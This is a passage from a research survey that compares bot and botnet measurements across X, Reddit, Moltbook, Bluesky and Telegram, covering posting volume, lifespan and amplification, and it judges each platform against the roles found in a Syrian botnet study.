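Payments for views on X have produced another kind of account that does not fit the older categories well. In July 2023 the company began to share advertising revenue with users based on how many people saw their posts. Accounts that Japanese users call "impression zombies" soon began to post meaningless replies under popular posts to collect views. After an earthquake in Ishikawa Prefecture on 1 January 2024, some posted fake requests for rescue.

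Uehara and Murayama (2026), in *Impression Zombies*, collected 9,909 replies to 101 very popular Japanese posts between 11 and 18 July 2024. They could retrieve the profiles of 5,497 of the accounts that posted these replies, and labelled 993 (18%) as impression zombies. In a separate exercise, four people judged the replies and attributed 44% to zombies.

| Mean posts per day | Impression zombies | Other users |
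|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 42.9 | 14.0 |
| Accounts under 500 days old | 87.2 | 13.6 |

Uehara and Murayama labelled accounts by their name, profile language, paid verification mark and the content of their replies, not by posting rate. The difference in volume therefore does not result from the labelling, unlike in studies whose labellers treated frequent posting as a sign of automation. However, the rates are lifetime averages, so they understate how much an older account now posts if it became a zombie only recently. This may partly explain why the newer accounts appear to post twice as often.

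The average zombie posts 43 times a day, or about 300 times a week, and the average newer one posts about 610 times a week. Both rates fall between the limits for peripheral and core bots in the Syrian botnet. Those roles would make little sense here anyway, because each account earns money from its own views and gains nothing by retweeting others. There may also be no botnet, only many people with the same incentive.

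Many of the zombies may not be bots either. Their activity peaked at 15:00, three hours after that of other users, and was higher on Sundays and Mondays. Uehara and Murayama concluded that people were probably involved. The profiles support this, as phrases such as "cricket lover" and "govt teacher" were far more common among the zombies, and some wrote in Hindi. If the times are in Japanese time, 15:00 is 11:30 in India, so the later peak may reflect people there posting around midday.

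To identify the zombies' replies, the researchers compared the meaning of each reply with that of the post above it. Their program was 92% accurate, but it sometimes failed when a zombie copied the original post word for word, because the copy matched the subject perfectly. Retweet share would not have helped, and counting replies would not have been enough, since many people also reply to popular posts.

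### What researchers can still collect on X

Most of the work on Twitter botnets depended on free data. In 2018 Wright and Anise used one ordinary developer account, within Twitter's normal limits. It could send 900 requests every 15 minutes and look up 100 accounts with each, which allowed 8.6 million lookups a day:

900 × 4 × 24 × 100 = 8,640,000

They gathered 88 million profiles and 576 million tweets this way, and published their software so that others could do the same. Elmas and colleagues needed the same free access in 2020 to retrieve the purchased bots' timelines.

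The end of free access in February 2023 made such projects much harder to repeat. Uehara and Murayama's data cover eight days and fewer than 10,000 replies. This was enough data to describe the accounts, but Uehara and Murayama had to estimate posting rates from profile totals and could not have measured lifespans. Some teams can still work on a large scale. Toya and colleagues used billions of reposts, but their data included only posts that had already drawn many reactions, so it would not include a botnet whose members mostly retweet one another's obscure posts.

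Applying the Syrian measurements to a botnet on X today would require its members' complete timelines over several months, including those of accounts that X removes during that time. Someone would have to start collecting them before the removals, and so before anyone could be sure that the accounts belonged to a botnet.

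## Tests on other platforms

Some platforms are easier to observe than X, but the Syrian scheme relies on retweets, which not all of them have. Before applying it to a platform without retweets, a researcher has to decide what to count instead.

### What stands in for a post or a retweet

| Platform | What counts as a post | Closest thing to a retweet | Are account endings visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
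| Reddit | A submission, which starts a discussion, or a comment | A crosspost, which shares a submission with another community | Partly. The last post is visible, but the account may still exist |
| Telegram | A message in a group or channel, or a comment under a channel's post | A forward | Partly. Removed accounts often appear as "deleted", without a date |
| Bluesky | A post of up to 300 characters | A repost | Mostly. Takedowns appear in a public, dated record |
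| YouTube | A video or a comment | None on the platform itself | Partly. A removed channel's page may show a notice, without a date |

An account's weekly volume can change completely depending on which kinds of post are counted. A Reddit bot that converts miles to kilometres may comment thousands of times a week and never make a submission, so a count of submissions alone would be zero.

Normal volumes also differ between platforms. *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2025) examines one hour of TikTok activity, in which the five busiest accounts each posted between 1,500 and 6,000 times. By comparison, the median Syrian core bot posted 1,641 tweets in a week. All five TikTok accounts had default usernames, and their posts averaged 1.9 views. No person could post 1,500 times in an hour by hand, but many automated accounts probably post far less, so the paper treats counts of such accounts as a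 rough lower bound on automation.

Bluesky is the closest of the four to Twitter. Its users can repost, quote and reply to one another's posts, as *PolitiSky24* (2025) describes, and it publishes a live stream of this activity. It also publishes its moderation decisions. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) collected the whole record for 2025, including 2.4 million labels on accounts. Many of these labels are only content warnings, but others mark takedowns, so a researcher can date an account's removal instead of guessing the date from when it stopped posting.

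The record covers only what Bluesky's moderators caught. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, Singh and colleagues judged 4.5 times as many to be harmful as the moderation service had labelled. They found that 99% of the posts labelled as spam were replies. A spam botnet on Bluesky might therefore have a retweet share near zero, but the study analysed posts and did not measure how much spammers repost.

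Forwards on Telegram are of limited use to a covert bot. *Digital occupation* (2025), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, explains that the platform has no home feed that shows people posts from unfamiliar channels. An operator can reach strangers more easily by commenting in channels those people already read, and can amplify a message by posting the same text from many accounts.

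A researcher could replace the retweet share with a copied share, the portion of an account's messages that repeat text another account has already posted. Unlike a retweet, a copy does not identify its source. If a script gives the same sentence to fifty accounts, the first to post it will look like a generator even though it has no special role.

### Eighteen types of Reddit bot

Reddit users often reply "good bot" or "bad bot" to an automated account, and two websites have counted these replies as votes. For the taxonomy they published in July 2026, Sun and colleagues retrieved the archived posts of every account with at least ten votes, a total of 3,389 bots. They left Reddit's official moderation bot, AutoModerator, out of most of the analysis because it had commented more than 600 million times.

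They began with 33 features of each bot's behaviour and kept 23. They chose these using principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of features along which accounts differ most. They ranked the features by their contribution to the first two combinations and kept the smallest set that accounted for 90% of the total contribution. Of the 23 features, three describe timing, four describe where and how a bot interacts, three describe language, and 13 cover topics such as gaming, sports and politics.

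Sun and colleagues then used hierarchical clustering, which joins the most similar accounts into small groups and similar groups into larger ones. They stopped at 18 groups, partly because of the silhouette score and partly because these groups were the easiest to interpret. A separate run with k-means gave a similar result. Some of the types specialise in a subject, such as technology or gaming. Others have a distinctive behaviour, such as posting only when a user summons them with a command. Four types do moderation or utility work.

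The number of active bots peaked during the COVID-19 pandemic and began to fall in early 2022, more than a year before Reddit announced that it would charge for its API. The mix of types hardly changed as the number of bots fell. Most types had appeared by 2016, and none had disappeared by 2026.

The boundaries between these types are weak. The average silhouette was 0.245 out of a possible 1. A bot with that score is only about a third farther from the nearest other group than from its own:

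1 ÷ (1 − 0.245) ≈ 1.32

By a common rule of thumb, an average score below 0.25 is little evidence of distinct groups. Scores tend to be low when a program uses many features at once, so the types may still be a useful summary. But many bots probably lie near a border between types and could have been assigned to either one.

The stable mix is also partly a product of the method. Each bot is assigned one type for its whole history, so a change in a bot's behaviour does not affect the mix. The politics bots may be an example. Around the time the API charges took effect in July 2023, they moved into adult-content communities and encouraged users to join a protest by pausing their posts and votes, but they were classified as politics bots throughout. Sun and colleagues also derived the types from all the years together, which makes short-lived types harder to notice. Grouping each year's activity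 separately would test the stability better.

Although the types were fixed, the amount each type posted varied a great deal. Conversational bots made far more submissions in late 2020 and early 2021, when hobbyists were running GPT-2, an early language model, in communities where bots imitated Reddit users. Nearly all of a bot's replies in these communities might go to other bots, which was the communities' openly stated purpose. In a covert botnet, the same pattern would suggest an attempt to deceive.

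The ten-vote minimum favours bots that last long enough to collect votes and that people recognise as bots. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that malicious bots may delete their accounts before reaching ten votes, and that the sample is mainly long-lived, active and helpful bots. They also warn that the fall in numbers may not mean less automation, because language models may have made bots harder to recognise.

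Topics make up 13 of the 23 features, so subject matter carries a lot of weight. A bot that posts football scores and one that posts anime summaries do much the same work but may be assigned to different types. The selection also removed the two features closest to the division between generators and repeaters: the share of a bot's posts that were unique and the share that were submissions instead of comments. Lifespan and replies to other bots were never among the original 33 features. The Syrian roles therefore had little chance of appearing in this taxonomy, even if some of the bots had played them.

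### A forum meant only for AI agents

Moltbook is a forum where only AI agents are supposed to post, while people watch. This makes it useful for studying post volume and lifespan where automation is the norm, although some people may have got past its weak checks.

Price and colleagues report that in the forum's first 12 days, 40.8% of accounts only posted, 32.4% only commented and 26.7% did both. Of the accounts that posted, 67.6% did so once. Only 6.7% of all accounts posted or commented more than 20 times. The forum was built for bots, so a rule that required more than 20 contributions to classify an account as a bot would have missed 93% of its accounts.

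Of the 11,050 accounts that only posted or only commented, 6,979 (63%) acted just once. An account with a single action has to fall into one of these two groups, so much of the apparent split between posting and commenting reflects low activity rather than a division of roles.

*The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period and shows more repeat posting. It contains 2.6 million posts from 175,886 accounts, collected over 78 days. Only 28.5% of these accounts posted just once, the median was four posts, and the busiest account posted 14,165 times. One likely reason for the difference is that accounts had more time to post again. The length of the observation may not explain all of it, because the two projects also collected posts differently and both missed some during busy periods.

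The daily rhythm changed too. In the first 12 days, six hours of the day accounted for 54.8% of posts, compared with the 25% expected from an even spread. Over the 78 days, each hour accounted for between 3.45% and 5.34% of posts. A strong daily rhythm is weak evidence that people are writing the posts, because it may only reflect when people start their agents.

According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, 32.4% of those in its data. The busiest wrote 46,074, about 28 times what the median Syrian core bot posted in a week. Nearly all of the four accounts' comments with known times were posted on 5 February 2026. Only 256 were posted on other days, the earliest on 31 January. An account that commented on both dates would have a lifespan of at least five days but would have posted almost all its comments on one day.

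Price and colleagues could retrieve at most 100 comments per post, so their data missed many comments on the most popular posts. Such a limit most affects the busiest accounts, which are the ones a researcher searching for core bots would want to find.

Moltbook has no direct equivalent of the Syrian retweets, but many accounts posted identical text. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports that 136 accounts posted the same command 2,411 times, and treats this as the largest coordinated operation on the site. The command created units of CLAW, a cryptocurrency token. Anyone who wanted the token had to use the same format, so the accounts may have had many owners. Identical text is better evidence of common control when people would normally choose their own words.

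The comments do show a division that resembles generators and repeaters. Price and colleagues used an algorithm that scores each account as a "hub", which comments on accounts that attract attention, and as an "authority", which attracts comments from hubs. None of the top 20 hubs was also a top 20 authority. One authority received comments from 288 accounts and commented on only 12. But unlike a retweet, a comment does not pass a post on to new readers, and it may express disagreement with the post. The same pattern would also arise if many unconnected agents commented on a few popular accounts.

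The median lifespan of 2.48 minutes could mean that operators discarded their accounts, or that people tried an agent once out of curiosity. Neither explanation requires a botnet or a platform that removes accounts.

### Registered bots on Telegram

Telegram lets anyone create a registered bot, whose username must end in "bot". These bots made up 0.4% of users and sent 0.14% of messages in the data for *TeraGram* (2026). The figures don't include covert bots, which use ordinary accounts without this suffix.

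Researchers who study registered bots at least know that the accounts are automated. In *Automating Terror*, Alrhmoun, Winter and Kertész (2023) studied 106 such bots in Telegram groups and channels that supported the Islamic State, using data from February to September 2021. The bots' median lifespan was about one day, the mean 18 days and the longest 213 days. Telegram had removed some of the bots, and their administrators had shut down others.

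These lifespans understate how long the services lasted. Supporters recreated one Urdu-language bot about half a dozen times, each time under a slightly different name. A count by username would record several short-lived bots, although users had much the same service throughout.

Alrhmoun and colleagues sorted the bots in the main part of the network by hand into 49 content bots, which distributed material, and 27 admin bots, which did jobs like admitting members and blocking spammers. One of the network's two communities had 20 admin bots and 7 content bots, and the other had 42 content bots and 7 admin bots.

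Searching for propaganda bots among the busiest accounts would have turned up mainly admin bots. The community with mostly admin bots posted 30,251 messages, or about 1,120 per bot, while the one with mostly content bots posted 6,284, or about 128 per bot. The Syrian scheme has no administrator category because Twitter had no groups for a bot to run.

Alrhmoun and colleagues also describe a core and a periphery, but in the network sense. The core consists mainly of well-connected bots, and the periphery mostly of groups and channels.

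In *Automating Social Interactions*, Alrhmoun later compared Islamic State, far-right and pro-Russian networks on Telegram. The best-connected accounts included bots in the first two networks but were all human in the third. If he identified bots by their registration, as the earlier study had, he would have counted covert bots as human. This is a concern for the pro-Russian network because other researchers have found thousands of accounts posting pro-Russian messages in ways that suggest automation.

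### Covert accounts on Telegram

Two studies describe bot-like accounts on Telegram. *Characterizing and Detecting Propaganda-Spreading Accounts on Telegram* (Kireev, Mykhno and colleagues, 2024) covers political, news and entertainment channels, most of them Russian-speaking, from August to October 2023. The researchers called the accounts "propaganda accounts" because they could not prove that software ran them. DFRLab and the company OpenMinds studied comments from January 2024 to April 2025, mainly in channels for people in Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine.

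| | Kireev and colleagues | DFRLab |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 6,250 | 3,634 |
| Volume | About 12.5 messages per account in two months | Mean of 84 comments a day, median of 50 |
| Lifespan | Under one day for more than half | From one day to "extended periods" |
| Signs of amplification | Many accounts posted identical text | About two-thirds of comments were not unique |

Kireev and colleagues first labelled accounts by hand, looking for odd usernames and for replies that ignored what the other person had said. They then searched for other accounts that had posted any of the same long messages, added those accounts' messages to the search, and repeated this until they found no more accounts. When they drew a network of accounts that shared text, the propaganda accounts formed one large cluster. This was largely inevitable because the search selected accounts that shared text. Lists built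 from retweets have the same limitation.

The usernames are better evidence of common control. The search used only repeated text to find accounts, but 6,184 of the 6,250 accounts had usernames that looked like random strings of letters, such as "fymopexiruf". Ordinary users rarely chose such names.

DFRLab's volume figures also need care, because its researchers selected accounts partly for commenting unusually often. The researchers describe the daily averages as comments in occupied-territory channels, but the averages more likely include comments in other channels too. The 3,634 accounts left 316,790 comments in the occupied-territory channels, or about 87 each, so at 84 a day nearly every account would have been active there for only one day.

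The choice of channels can change how an account is classified. One account posted 1,391 comments in 65 channels and chats on 11 May 2024, its only day of activity, or about one every 36 seconds for 14 hours. Only 29 of these comments were in occupied-territory channels. The written version of the Syrian rule classifies the account as a short-lived core bot if the data cover all 65 channels and chats, but as a peripheral bot if they cover only the occupied-territory channels.

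Most of the accounts fit neither role. The median of 50 comments a day, or 350 a week, lies between the limits of 70 and 1,000. Unlike the Syrian core bots, these bots were also active at about the same hours as real users, so their hours of activity would not have identified them as bots.

Short lifespans are the clearest similarity to the Syrian botnet, but lifespan means something different in each study. Kireev and colleagues measured the time between an account's first and last message in the channels they watched. Moderators of individual channels deleted between 20% and 95% of the propaganda messages, and an account banned from one channel could keep posting in another that the researchers did not follow. Their data also covered only two months, so it could not include a long-lived bot by the Syrian study's definition, which required more than 25 weeks.

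DFRLab's longer collection shows that some accounts stopped posting at about the same time. In April 2024, 208 accounts stopped within three days while at least 110 new ones appeared. On 3 September, 124 accounts stopped, and 159 new ones became active on 5 and 6 September. Telegram probably removed the old accounts and the operator replaced them. If so, the short-lived accounts were ordinary losses in a continuing campaign, whereas Abokhodair and colleagues suspected that the short-lived Syrian bots were prototypes.

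In DFRLab's data, the accounts that survived longest tended to post less often, apparently because Telegram removed the busiest ones quickly. Kireev and colleagues found that longer-lived accounts sent more messages in total. These findings are compatible because an account that posts 20 times a day for 100 days sends more than one that posts 1,000 times and disappears within a day. Ranking accounts by total posts could therefore reverse the order given by weekly volume.

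Neither study could identify a generator. The accounts repeated text that may have originally come from a file or a language model rather than an account. DFRLab found signs that operators were using language models to turn one message into hundreds of variations, which makes even the copying harder to trace. The bots mostly left separate comments instead of replying to other commenters, so counting replies between bots would not reveal a core either.

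From about April 2024, DFRLab found a group of accounts that specialised by audience, posting mainly in occupied-territory channels and concentrating on praise for Russia and its local administrations. Kireev and colleagues had found no specialisation by topic in their 2023 data. An operator may therefore divide the work by place or subject while all the accounts behave much alike, and the three Syrian measurements would not show that division.

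People in the peripheral role, who spread a bot's messages without knowing their source, are just as hard to find. Real people replied to the propaganda accounts about as often as they replied to one another (an average of 0.42 replies per propaganda message and 0.43 per ordinary message), but someone who replies may be arguing with the bot. To find those who spread its messages unknowingly, a researcher would need to trace forwards and copied text into other groups, including private ones that outsiders cannot see.
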